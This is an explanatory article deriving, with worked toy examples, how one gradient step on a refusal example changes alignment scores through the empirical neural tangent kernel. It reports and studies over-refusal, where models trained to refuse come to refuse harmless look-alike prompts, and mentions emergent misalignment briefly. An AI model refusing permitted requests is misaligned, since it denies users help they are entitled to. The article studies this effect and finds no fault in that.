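# How one gradient step on a single supervised example changes the probability of aligned completions: the empirical neural tangent kernel account

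## The question, and the concepts needed to answer it

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that already writes fluent text, usually on a modest set of prompts paired with the completions a developer wants. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, among other things. Each training step changes parameters that the model uses for all its outputs, so a step on one prompt also changes the probabilities of its answers to other prompts, usually slightly. The empirical neural tangent kernel account is a way to calculate this side effect for one step on one example and convert it into a change in the probability that the model's answers meet some standard, such as safety.

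Suppose a developer trains a model for one step on the prompt "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" paired with a short refusal. Does the model become more likely to refuse a different harmful request that never appeared in training? Does it also become less helpful to a manager who asks, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed both of these prompts, plus a plainly harmless one about hurricanes, through a whole fine-tuning run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals, and tracked the total probability it gave to a fixed list of refusal sentences. Even on the hurricane prompt, that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. Two larger models trained the same way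 came to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusals of harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", also rose past 20%. So over a whole run the answer to both questions is yes. It is hard to infer the effect of any one step from this, because thousands of examples act on the model together and the 20,000 ordinary ones presumably make refusals less likely.

The *training example* is the single prompt and completion that supplies the gradient step, and its quantities carry the index $u$. An *evaluation prompt* is any prompt on which we observe the effect, and its quantities carry the index $o$. The letters come from the terms "updating example" and "observing example" in Ren (2025). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* illustrates the idea with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the classifier gave more probability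 to the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks like a 4, while its output for the less similar image of a 0 hardly changed. Whether refusals spread from one prompt to another also depends on similarity, but in the network's gradients, which may not match a human reader's judgment of which prompts belong together.

### From logits to the probability of a completion

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of size $V$. At each position the network takes in the prompt and all the text so far and computes $V$ real numbers, the *logits* $z$, one for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

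$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "Sure", "Well" and "Sorry", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising only the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to 1 increases its probability to 0.212 and lowers those of "Sure" to 0.576 and "Well" to 0.212. Adding the same constant to all three logits changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Any increase in one token's probability reduces the combined probability of the others.

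The probability of a whole completion $y$ of length $L$ on a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$ (the *prefix*). A ten-token refusal with probability 0.9 at every position has a probability of only about 0.35 as a whole. There are $V^L$ possible completions of length $L$, so almost every individual completion is extremely improbable. For this reason, "how likely is the model to refuse?" can't be a question about one sentence. It concerns the combined probability of a huge set of completions that all count as refusals, and any useful theory has to say how that combined probability moves.

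The first few tokens strongly affect whether a completion is aligned, because every later token depends on them. A completion that begins "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal. Lu and colleagues rely on this when they restrict their analysis to the first generated token. This makes the calculation much easier, but it misses any answer that starts politely and later turns into a refusal, or the reverse.

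### One step of supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning the developer provides the desired completion outright, and training raises its probability. The quantity that training lowers is the *loss*, here the negative log-probability of the desired completion:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l^u \mid x_u, y_{<l}^u).$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, which at one position has the general form $-\sum_i p_i \log \pi_i$, where $p$ is the target distribution over the next token. With a single training example, $p$ puts all of its weight on the token that actually comes next (a *one-hot* target), so only that token's term remains in the sum. In the toy case with "Sorry" as the target, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.090 \approx 2.41$. If the model had given "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.

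The prefix in the formula comes from the developer's text, so at every position the model predicts the next token after that text, even if it would have written something else. This is called *teacher forcing*. The toy model strongly prefers "Sure" as the first token, but training computes its second prediction with "Sorry" as the first token. A *causal mask*, which stops each position from using later tokens, lets the network compute all $L$ predictions in one pass. As Ren points out, when the model later generates text for a user, it continues from its own tokens instead. The training example therefore has exactly one prefix per position, while the model may produce any of an enormous number of prefixes on an evaluation prompt, and the theory has to weight each by its probability.

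The step itself is gradient descent. With $\theta$ for the vector of all the model's parameters,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the *learning rate* $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the step.

At one position in the training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $\pi - p$, so adjusting the logits directly would reduce the loss fastest in the direction $p - \pi$. This difference, target minus prediction, is the *residual*. In the toy case it is $(-0.665, -0.245, +0.910)$, which pushes strongly towards "Sorry" and away from "Sure". If the model had already given "Sorry" a probability of 0.99, the largest entry would be 0.01, and the step would change the model's outputs very little on this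 prompt or any other.

Gradient descent changes logits indirectly, by updating parameters, so each update alters logits everywhere. The *empirical neural tangent kernel* (eNTK) converts a residual at a training position into a logit change at another position. It is a matrix of inner products between the parameter gradients of the logits at the two positions.

The account includes only the part of the change proportional to $\eta$ and omits terms of order $\eta^2$ and higher, which is reasonable for a small step. It also assumes plain gradient descent on one example, whereas developers normally train on batches with optimisers such as AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients.

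### The aligned set and the alignment score

Besides the probabilities of tokens and completions, we need a way to specify which completions are good. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines an *aligned set* $\mathcal{A}$, the set of all prompt-completion *pairs* that meet a stated criterion.

The set of aligned completions has to be defined as prompt-completion pairs because the same completion can be aligned for one prompt and not for another. For example, one refusal in the training data reads, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It is aligned as a response to a request for a weapon, but not to the question about the Python process, if the criterion treats a needless refusal as a failure.

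The *alignment score* $S$ is then the probability that the model lands in this set:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \left[ \sum_{y} \mathbb{I}[(x,y) \in \mathcal{A}] \; \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

$S$ is the probability that a prompt $x$ drawn from a stated distribution $p(x)$ and a completion sampled from the model form a pair in $\mathcal{A}$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the pair is in $\mathcal{A}$ and 0 otherwise.

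Whether training raises or lowers $S$ can depend on the prompt distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the refusal probability from 0.60 to 0.70 on harmful prompts and from 0.05 to 0.20 on harmless look-alikes, and that any non-refusal to a look-alike counts as aligned. Over harmful prompts alone, $S$ rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Over an even mixture of the two, the same training lowers $S$ from 0.775 to 0.75. A claim that a step "improved alignment" therefore means little unless we know both $\mathcal{A}$ and $p(x)$.

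"Aligned" is also only a label for whatever the criterion selects. Huang and colleagues apply the same mathematics to film reviews, where the aligned completions are those with positive sentiment, and to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data makes a model behave badly across many topics. For emergent misalignment, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the *harmful* answers, so a high $S$ is undesirable.

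Nobody can list the members of $\mathcal{A}$, so in practice a *judge*, human or machine, decides case by case. Write $J(x,y) = 1$ if the judge accepts the pair and 0 if not. Sampling $N$ prompts with completions and averaging the verdicts gives the estimate

$$\hat{S}_J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i).$$

The sampling error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For independent yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. Huang and colleagues mostly use 1,000 prompts per measurement, for a maximum standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but their test of emergent misalignment has only 44 prompts, for a maximum of about 7.5 points. Some of their training runs last 1,024 steps. Even if $S$ rose from 0 to 1 over such a run, the average step would change it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A typical single step therefore changes $S$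 far too little to detect by sampling at this scale, so experiments on $S$ have to measure changes over many steps.

Taking more samples does not remove the judge's own errors. To judge safety, Huang and colleagues use ShieldGemma-9B, a language model built for content moderation. They give it five policies (against hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information) and ask whether the response violates any of them. They count a response as safe if the verdict begins with "No". They describe this judge's error as known to be small, which may well be right for this use.

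None of the five policies concerns helpfulness. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" violates no policy on any prompt, so a judge that follows these instructions will accept it after the Python question just as it does after a request for a weapon. This doesn't matter in the safety experiments, where all the test prompts are malicious, but it means that this kind of safety score can answer only the first of the two opening questions. Answering the second requires harmless prompts and a judge that counts refusals against the model. Lu and colleagues do roughly this with benchmarks of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

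### Where the account comes from

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel to describe how a network's outputs evolve under gradient descent. They proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a finite network, it changes with the parameters. The empirical kernel is computed on the actual finite network at its current parameters, which is all that a single step requires. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied it to language models to explain why the probabilities of particular responses rise or fall during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues (2026) added the alignment score, and with it a formula that covers all possible completions instead of a chosen few.

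The formula starts with the residual at each position of the training completion, which the eNTK converts into a change in the logits at each position of a possible answer to the evaluation prompt. It then measures how much that change favours tokens typical of aligned completions over tokens typical of non-aligned ones, and weights the result by how uncertain it still is whether the answer will be aligned. If the prefix already guarantees or rules out an aligned answer, the weight is zero because the next token can't change the outcome. The formula sums the weighted values over positions, averages over the prefixes the model would produce and over the evaluation prompts, and multiplies by the learning rate.

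In the opening case, a logit shift towards "Sorry" on a second harmful request increases $S$. The same shift on the manager's question about cutting jobs decreases $S$ if $\mathcal{A}$ counts needless refusals as failures, because the tokens typical of aligned completions to that question are those that begin a helpful answer.

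## How one step changes the logits on another prompt

The model produces logits $z_u$ at one position in the training example and logits $z_o$ at one position in a possible answer to the evaluation prompt. Both depend on the same parameters $\theta$, even if the two texts share no words.

### From the loss to the logit change

The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\log \pi_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Since the target probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1, the loss at the training position is

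$$\mathcal{L}_u = -\sum_i p_i \log \pi_{u,i} = -\sum_i p_i z_{u,i} + \log \sum_j e^{z_{u,j}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token $k$ gives $-p_k$ from the first term and $e^{z_{u,k}} / \sum_j e^{z_{u,j}} = \pi_{u,k}$ from the second. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore $\pi_u - p$, the negative of the residual.

Now we need the dependence of the logits on the parameters. Let $J_u = \partial z_u / \partial \theta$ be the matrix of slopes (the *Jacobian*), with one row for each of the $V$ tokens and one column for each of the $d$ parameters. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u = J_u^\top (\pi_u - p)$. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient, so the parameters change by

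$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J_u^\top (p - \pi_u).$$

Each row of $J_u$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises one token's logit at the training position. The step sums these $V$ directions, weighting each by the corresponding entry of the residual.

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new logits at the evaluation position: $z_o(\theta + \Delta\theta) = z_o(\theta) + J_o \Delta\theta + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^2)$. Substituting the parameter change gives

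$$\Delta z_o = \eta \, K(o,u) \, (p - \pi_u) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K(o,u) = J_o J_u^\top.$$

The matrix $K(o,u)$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is $V \times V$, because $J_o$ is $V \times d$ and $J_u^\top$ is $d \times V$. We evaluate both Jacobians at the parameters before the step.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "Sorry", "I", "Sure" and "Here". At the training position the model gives them probabilities $\pi_u = (0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2)$, and the developer's completion begins with "Sorry". The residual is then $(0.8, -0.1, -0.5, -0.2)$. If the kernel is 0.5 times the identity matrix and $\eta = 0.1$, the logits at the evaluation position change by

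$$\Delta z_o = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0.8, -0.1, -0.5, -0.2) = (0.04, -0.005, -0.025, -0.01).$$

The shift depends on $\eta$ and the kernel only through their product. A learning rate of 0.00001, which is more usual for fine-tuning, would produce the same shift with a coupling of 5,000.

The logit of "Sure" falls five times as far as that of "I" because the model gave "Sure" five times the probability on the *training* prompt. The calculation doesn't use the model's probabilities on the evaluation prompt, although the kernel reflects what the network computes there. Suppose the evaluation prompt is the manager's question about cutting jobs, to which "Sure" or "Here" would be a good start. If the coupling is still 0.5, its logits shift towards "Sorry" by exactly the same amounts as those of a second harmful request. If the coupling is 0.05, the shift is a tenth as large. So at the level of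 logits, whether a refusal spreads to the wrong prompts depends on how different the kernel is for those prompts.

### Inside the kernel

Written out, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$K_{ij}(o,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial z_{o,i}}{\partial \theta_k} \, \frac{\partial z_{u,j}}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

A parameter adds a positive term if increasing it moves the logit of token $j$ at the training position and the logit of token $i$ at the evaluation position in the same direction. The term is negative if the two logits move in opposite directions, and zero if the parameter affects only one of them. The sum of these terms is how much the logit of token $i$ at the evaluation position rises per unit of upward push on the logit of token $j$ at the training position, per unit of learning rate. The sum includes only trained parameters, so freezing part of the network removes that part's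 contribution.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this matrix has 22.5 billion entries for each pair of positions, which take up about 45 gigabytes at two bytes each. Lu and colleagues use an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory, even though they look only at the first token. You can find the effect of a particular step without building the kernel, by taking the step and comparing the logits before and after. The kernel is useful for explaining why the logits moved as they did.

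The kernel is a sum over parameters, so we can split it by layer. We can calculate the last layer's contribution exactly. A language model typically computes its logits as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, a vector of $D$ numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text so far, and $W$ is an output matrix with one row per token. Assume first that the output layer is *untied*, so the network uses $W$ nowhere else. The logit of token $i$ is $\sum_b W_{ib} h_b$. Its slope with respect to $W_{ab}$ is $h_b$ if $a = i$ and zero otherwise, because each row of $W$ affects only one token's logit.

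For two different tokens, $i \neq j$, every term in the sum therefore contains a zero. For the same token, the sum is $\sum_b h_{o,b} h_{u,b}$, the dot product of the two hidden states. The output layer contributes

$$K^{\text{out}}(o,u) = (h_o \cdot h_u) \, I,$$

where $I$ is the $V \times V$ identity matrix. All other parameters, call them $\phi$, affect the logits only through $h$. With $J^h = \partial h / \partial \phi$, the full kernel is

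$$K(o,u) = (h_o \cdot h_u)\, I \; + \; W \left[ J^h_o \, (J^h_u)^\top \right] W^\top.$$

The four-token example thus has the same kernel as training only the output layer on two texts with $h_o \cdot h_u = 0.5$. With this kernel, the training example's push on the logit of "Sorry" affects only the logit of "Sorry" on the evaluation prompt. If the dot product were negative, the same step would *lower* that logit, and if the hidden states were orthogonal, the output layer's update would not change any logits on the evaluation prompt.

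The second term can couple different tokens. In the simplest case, the $D \times D$ matrix in brackets is a number $c$ times the identity. The entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $c \, (w_i \cdot w_j)$, where $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for token $i$. If $c$ is positive, an upward push on one token also raises the logits of tokens whose rows point in a similar direction.

This could matter a lot for refusals, because they often begin with "I" ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"). Suppose the earlier layers add a coupling of 0.2 between "Sorry" and "I", in both directions, without changing the rest of the kernel. The logit of "I" now changes by $0.1 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.1) = +0.011$ instead of falling by 0.005, and the logit of "Sorry" rises by 0.038 instead of 0.04. A step on "Sorry" now also raises the logit of a second way to start a refusal, even though the training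 target pushed against that token. A scalar kernel can't produce this effect, and it would be surprising if a real model's kernel were close to scalar.

Many smaller models tie the output layer, meaning they use the same matrix $W$ to turn input tokens into vectors, so $W$ also affects $h$. The kernel still contains the identity term, but the gradients with respect to $W$ have additional parts from its use at the input. The kernel therefore also includes the products of these input parts with each other and with the output part.

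### From logits to log-probabilities

Differentiating $\log \pi_{o,i} = z_{o,i} - \log \sum_j e^{z_{o,j}}$ turns the logit change into a change in log-probability. To first order,

$$\Delta \log \pi_{o,i} = \Delta z_{o,i} - \sum_j \pi_{o,j} \, \Delta z_{o,j}.$$

Each token's log-probability changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change, where the average weights every token by its current probability. In matrix form this is $\Delta \log \pi_o = A_o \Delta z_o$ with $A_o = I - \mathbf{1}\pi_o^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $V$ ones. Combining it with the formula for $\Delta z_o$ yields the central result of Ren and Sutherland:

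$$\Delta \log \pi_o = -\eta \, A_o \, K(o,u) \, G_u + O(\eta^2), \qquad G_u = \pi_u - p.$$

They write the first factor with the same calligraphic letter that Huang and colleagues use for the aligned set. The two have nothing to do with each other. $A_o$ is a matrix that depends only on the model's current probabilities at the evaluation position, and it would be the same if nobody had ever defined what counts as aligned. (Anyone who checks the algebra should also know that the appendix to Ren and Sutherland's October 2024 preprint prints this matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The expression $I - \mathbf{1}\pi_o^\top$ is correct.)

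$A_o$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If all logits rise by the same amount, $A_o$ cancels the change. If only one logit rises, by $\delta$, that token's log-probability increases by $(1 - \pi)\delta$, where $\pi$ is its current probability. For $\delta = 0.04$ and $\pi = 0.2$ the increase is 0.032, but for a token that already has probability 0.99 it is only 0.0004. Ren calls this a self-stabilising effect. A token can also become less likely when its logit rises. For example, a token whose logit rises by 0.01 loses probability if the probability-weighted average logit change is 0.02.

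$G_u$ sets the direction and strength of the push. It is the negative of the residual, so the minus sign at the front of the formula makes the push follow the residual itself. Of the factors in the formula, $G_u$ depends most directly on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one. Ren and Sutherland find that its one-step formula has the same $A_o$ as supervised fine-tuning and a similar kernel, so the two methods differ mainly in $G_u$.

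The kernel measures how similar the two texts are for the model. Ren and Sutherland summarize it by its Frobenius norm $\|K\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and say that a larger norm means the step is likely to influence the evaluation prompt more. Even this norm takes a lot of computation, so Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, estimate a lower bound on it instead. For one observed token $y$, the size of the log-probability change can't exceed $\eta \, \|a_{o,y}\| \, \|K\|_F \, \|G_u\|$, where $a_{o,y}$ is the row of $A_o$ for that token. They measure the change that training produces and divide it by $\|a_{o,y}\| \, \|G_u\|$. The result is a lower bound on $\|K\|_F$ up to the factor $\eta$, which is the same for all examples at a fixed learning rate.

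Their own results suggest that the norm is not enough to predict harm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles, then measured how much it forgot about locating objects in pictures, a skill it already had. One training set contained reasoning written by GPT-4o, and another contained correct reasoning from a copy of the small model that had already learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning. The GPT-4o text generally had the smaller lower bound but did more damage. Accuracy on one object-location benchmark fell from 88.8% to 74.2% after training on the GPT-4o text, and to 84.6% after training on the other set. This may be partly because a lower bound can be far below the true value. The norm also doesn't show the direction of the change, since $K$ and $-K$ have the same norm but one raises exactly the logits that the other lowers.

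### Whole completions

The loss of a whole completion is a sum over its $L$ positions, so its gradient is a sum too, and the single-position result extends by addition. At position $m$ of an answer to the evaluation prompt,

$$\Delta z_{o,m} = \eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} K_{m,l} \, (p_l - \pi_{u,l}) + O(\eta^2), \qquad K_{m,l} = J_{o,m} J_{u,l}^\top.$$

Multiplying the change in logits at position $m$ by the matrix $A$ for that position gives the change in log-probabilities there. An answer of $M$ tokens has a separate $V \times V$ kernel for each pair of a training-completion position and an answer position, so a 20-token training completion and a 30-token answer involve 600 kernels.

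Every training position can affect every evaluation position. When the developer trains on "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the push towards "can't" also changes the logits for the *first* token on another prompt. This effect may be weak because the text preceding the two positions is quite different, but the formula includes it. The single-position version that Lu and colleagues apply to the first token has no terms for effects between different positions.

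Teacher forcing and causal masking make this simple sum possible. Under teacher forcing, the text before each training position does not depend on $\theta$, so the logits at position $l$ are a smooth function of $\theta$ with an ordinary Jacobian. If the model generated its own prefix during training, a change in $\theta$ would also change the probability of that prefix, and $J_{u,l}$ would not include this effect.

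Without the causal mask, the network could copy token $l$ from its input, and the product of the $L$ probabilities would no longer be the probability of the completion.

With the mask in place, Ren and Sutherland can treat the prompt and response together as one input, and their kernel depends on both. The evaluation prompt can be the training prompt with a different response attached, so they can study how training on one answer to a question affects another answer to the same question. The analyst has to choose that other answer, and its total log-probability changes by the sum of the changes for its $M$ tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the answer's preceding tokens.

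### Is influence mutual?

The kernel couples prompts $u$ and $o$ equally in both directions. Each entry is an inner product, which does not depend on the order of its two vectors, so $K_{ij}(o,u) = K_{ji}(u,o)$, or $K(u,o) = K(o,u)^\top$. Pushing the "Sorry" logit at $u$ therefore changes the "I" logit at $o$ by the same amount as pushing the "I" logit at $o$ changes the "Sorry" logit at $u$.

When the two positions are the same, the loss there changes by $-\eta \, r^\top K(u,u) \, r = -\eta \, \|J_u^\top r\|^2$ to first order, where $r = p - \pi_u$ is the residual. This change is never positive, so a small enough step can't raise the loss on the example it trains on, though it can raise the loss on another example.

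Log-probabilities are symmetric as well, provided that we compare the right ones. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The row of $A_o$ that belongs to token $y_o$ is $(e_{y_o} - \pi_o)^\top$, which is exactly the residual the evaluation position would have if $y_o$ were a training target there. A step on token $y_u$ at the training position therefore changes the log-probability of $y_o$ by

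$$\Delta \log \pi_o(y_o) = \eta \, (e_{y_o} - \pi_o)^\top K(o,u) \, (e_{y_u} - \pi_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

The right-hand side is a single number, so it equals its transpose, which is the change in $\log \pi_u(y_u)$ after a step on $y_o$ at the evaluation position. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem. It also holds for whole completions if the loss is summed over tokens. If the software averages the loss over tokens instead, as is common, the two effects differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the completions' lengths.

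Ren, however, reports that the influence between classes of handwritten digits is "not strictly symmetric", and attributes this to the factors $A$ and $G$. This does not contradict the theorem, because a natural comparison between two classes changes the labels as well as the order of the examples. Suppose we train on an image of a 4 and watch the label "4" on an image of a 9, then train on the 9 and watch the label "9" on the image of the 4. The second experiment uses a different label for each image, so the theorem does not apply to the pair. Equal changes in log-probability can also produce different changes in probability. An increase of 0.02 in log-probability adds about 0.01 to a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.00002 to a probability of 0.001.

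Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry to explain their forgetting results. Before fine-tuning, the model already assigned a fairly high probability to the reinforcement-learned reasoning, much higher than to the GPT-4o text. They take this as a sign that learning the older skills during pretraining had raised the probability of such reasoning. By symmetry, training on the reasoning should support the older skills, or at least interfere with them less.

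This explanation is plausible, but it applies a symmetry that holds for one small step from one set of parameters to the whole of pretraining. That requires the kernel to have kept roughly the same structure throughout. Pretraining text unrelated to locating objects might also have made the reasoning probable. A more direct test would take one step on the puzzle text and, separately from the same checkpoint, one step on the object-location text, then compare the two changes in log-probability.

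## How changed logits change the probability of an aligned completion

In the four-token example, the training step changed the logits at the evaluation position by $\Delta z_o = (0.04, -0.005, -0.025, -0.01)$ for "Sorry", "I", "Sure" and "Here". The effect on the alignment score $S$ also depends on the model's current probabilities at that position and on which answers count as aligned.

### One-token answers

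Suppose the evaluation prompt is a second harmful request, the answer is a single token, and the model's probabilities are $\pi_o = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2)$. "Sorry" and "I" count as aligned, so $S = 0.2$. Huang and colleagues prove the single-token case first, using only the softmax function and some rearranging.

Let $a$ be the vector with a 1 for each aligned token and a 0 for every other token, so that $S = a^\top \pi_o$. A small change in a token's probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so to first order

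$$\Delta \pi_{o,i} = \pi_{o,i} \Big( \Delta z_{o,i} - \sum_j \pi_{o,j} \Delta z_{o,j} \Big), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta \pi_o = B_o \, \Delta z_o, \quad B_o = \mathrm{Diag}(\pi_o) - \pi_o \pi_o^\top .$$

$B_o$ is the Jacobian of the softmax function. The change in the score is therefore $\Delta S = a^\top B_o \, \Delta z_o$.

Now write $\pi^+ = S$ for the probability of an aligned answer and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$. The *aligned posterior* $\tilde\pi^+$ is the distribution over tokens given that the answer is aligned. To get it, keep the probabilities of the aligned tokens, divide them by $\pi^+$, and set the rest to zero. The *non-aligned posterior* $\tilde\pi^-$ does the same for the other tokens. Together they give back the model's distribution, $\pi_o = \pi^+ \tilde\pi^+ + \pi^- \tilde\pi^-$, and so

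$$a^\top B_o = \pi^+ \tilde\pi^{+\top} - \pi^+ \pi_o^\top = \pi^+ \big( (1 - \pi^+)\, \tilde\pi^+ - \pi^- \tilde\pi^- \big)^\top = \pi^+ \pi^- (\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)^\top .$$

The difference $c = \tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-$ is the *contrast vector*. Substituting the formula for $\Delta z_o$ completes the proof:

$$\Delta S = \pi^+ \pi^- \, c^\top \Delta z_o + O(\|\Delta z_o\|^2) = \eta \, \pi^+ \pi^- \, c^\top K(o,u) \, (p - \pi_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

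In the example, $\tilde\pi^+ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and $\tilde\pi^- = (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25)$, so $c = (0.5, 0.5, -0.75, -0.25)$. The dot product of $c$ with the logit shift is $0.02 - 0.0025 + 0.01875 + 0.0025 = 0.03875$. Multiplying by $\pi^+\pi^- = 0.16$ gives $\Delta S \approx 0.0062$. Applying the softmax function to the new logits gives an exact score of 0.2063, an increase of 0.0063. The small difference comes from the higher-order terms.

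Almost half of the increase comes from the drop in the logit of "Sure", which has the largest entry in $c$. The increase also depends on how the kernel couples different tokens, not just on its overall strength. With the extra coupling of 0.2 between "Sorry" and "I" from the earlier calculation, the logit shift is $(0.038, 0.011, -0.025, -0.01)$, and $\Delta S$ rises to 0.0073.

The first-order change in the log-odds, $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, is $\Delta S / (\pi^+\pi^-) = c^\top \Delta z_o$. Multiplying by $\pi^+\pi^-$ converts this into a change in probability. An increase of 0.03875 in log-odds raises the probability by 0.0097 if $S$ is 0.5, but by only 0.0004 if $S$ is 0.99.

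Suppose the model's probabilities on the manager's question about cutting jobs are $(0.01, 0.01, 0.68, 0.30)$, with "Sure" and "Here" as the aligned tokens, and the coupling is again 0.5, so the logits shift by the same amounts. The log-odds of an aligned answer fall by 0.038, about as much as they rose on the harmful request, but $S$ falls by only 0.0007 because it starts at 0.98. On an even mixture of the two prompts, the average $S$ rises by 0.0027. If refusals keep spreading, the same fall in log-odds lowers $S$ by more. Once the model refuses the manager 10% of the time, another fall of 0.038 lowers $S$ by about 0.0034.

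### Answers of many tokens

A real answer has many tokens, and the first one rarely determines whether the answer is aligned. For example, "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I can show you how". Huang and colleagues therefore use the probability $q_m(i)$ that the finished answer will be aligned, given the prompt, the text before position $m$ and token $i$ at position $m$. This probability assumes that the model from before the gradient step generates the rest of the answer.

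Their first lemma follows from the product rule. To first order, the change in a completion's probability is a sum with one term per position, and each term changes that position's factor and leaves the others alone. Terms that change two or more factors at once are of second order. Now add up these terms over all aligned completions and group the completions that share their first $m$ tokens. Within a group, the factors before position $m$ are the same, and so is the changed factor. The remaining factors, summed over all continuations that end up aligned, are exactly $q_m(i)$. This gives the token-level decomposition (Lemma 2.4 in their paper):

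$$\Delta S = \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \sum_{m} \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<}(y_{<m}) \sum_{i} q_m(i) \, \Delta\pi_{o,m,i} + O(\|\Delta\pi\|^2).$$

Here $\pi_m^{<}(y_{<m})$ is the *prefix probability*, the chance that the model writes the text $y_{<m}$. A change after a prefix that the model almost never writes has almost no effect on $S$.

The decomposition still depends on everything that could happen later in the answer, through $q$. The next step folds this into the two posteriors. After a given prefix, the probability of an aligned ending is the average of $q$ over the next token, $\pi_m^+ = \sum_i \pi_{o,m,i} \, q_m(i)$, and $\pi_m^- = 1 - \pi_m^+$. By Bayes' rule the posteriors for the next token are

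$$\tilde\pi_m^+(i) = \frac{\pi_{o,m,i} \, q_m(i)}{\pi_m^+}, \qquad \tilde\pi_m^-(i) = \frac{\pi_{o,m,i} \, (1 - q_m(i))}{\pi_m^-}.$$

Entry $i$ of $q_m^\top B_{o,m}$ is $\pi_{o,m,i}(q_m(i) - \pi_m^+)$. Multiplying out $\pi_m^+\pi_m^-(\tilde\pi_m^+(i) - \tilde\pi_m^-(i))$ gives the same expression, so

$$q_m^\top B_{o,m} = \pi_m^+ \pi_m^- \, c_m^\top, \qquad c_m = \tilde\pi_m^+ - \tilde\pi_m^- .$$

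In the one-token case every $q$ is 0 or 1. In general the two posteriors overlap, since most tokens can appear in both kinds of answer. With this identity the decomposition becomes Huang and colleagues' Theorem 2.7:

$$\Delta S = \mathbb{E}_{x_o} \sum_m \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<}(y_{<m}) \; \pi_m^+ \pi_m^- \; c_m^\top \Delta z_{o,m} + O(\|\Delta z\|^2).$$

Suppose that in the running example $q = (0.95, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05)$, so "Sorry" leads to a refusal 95% of the time, "I" 60% of the time, and "Sure" and "Here" each 5% of the time. Then $\pi^+ = 0.195$ and $c = (0.48, 0.26, -0.55, -0.19)$. The first position contributes 0.0053 instead of 0.0062 because the first token no longer fully determines the outcome.

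The later positions now also contribute. Say the model has written "I" and the next token is either "can't", which guarantees a refusal, or "can", which rules one out. The prefix probability is 0.1 and $\pi^+\pi^- = 0.24$. If the step raises the logit of "can't" by 0.04 relative to "can", it adds $0.1 \times 0.24 \times 0.04 \approx 0.001$ to $\Delta S$. After "Sorry", the prefix probability is also 0.1, but $\pi^+\pi^-$ is 0.0475, so a shift of the same size adds at most 0.0002.

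### Which logit shifts count

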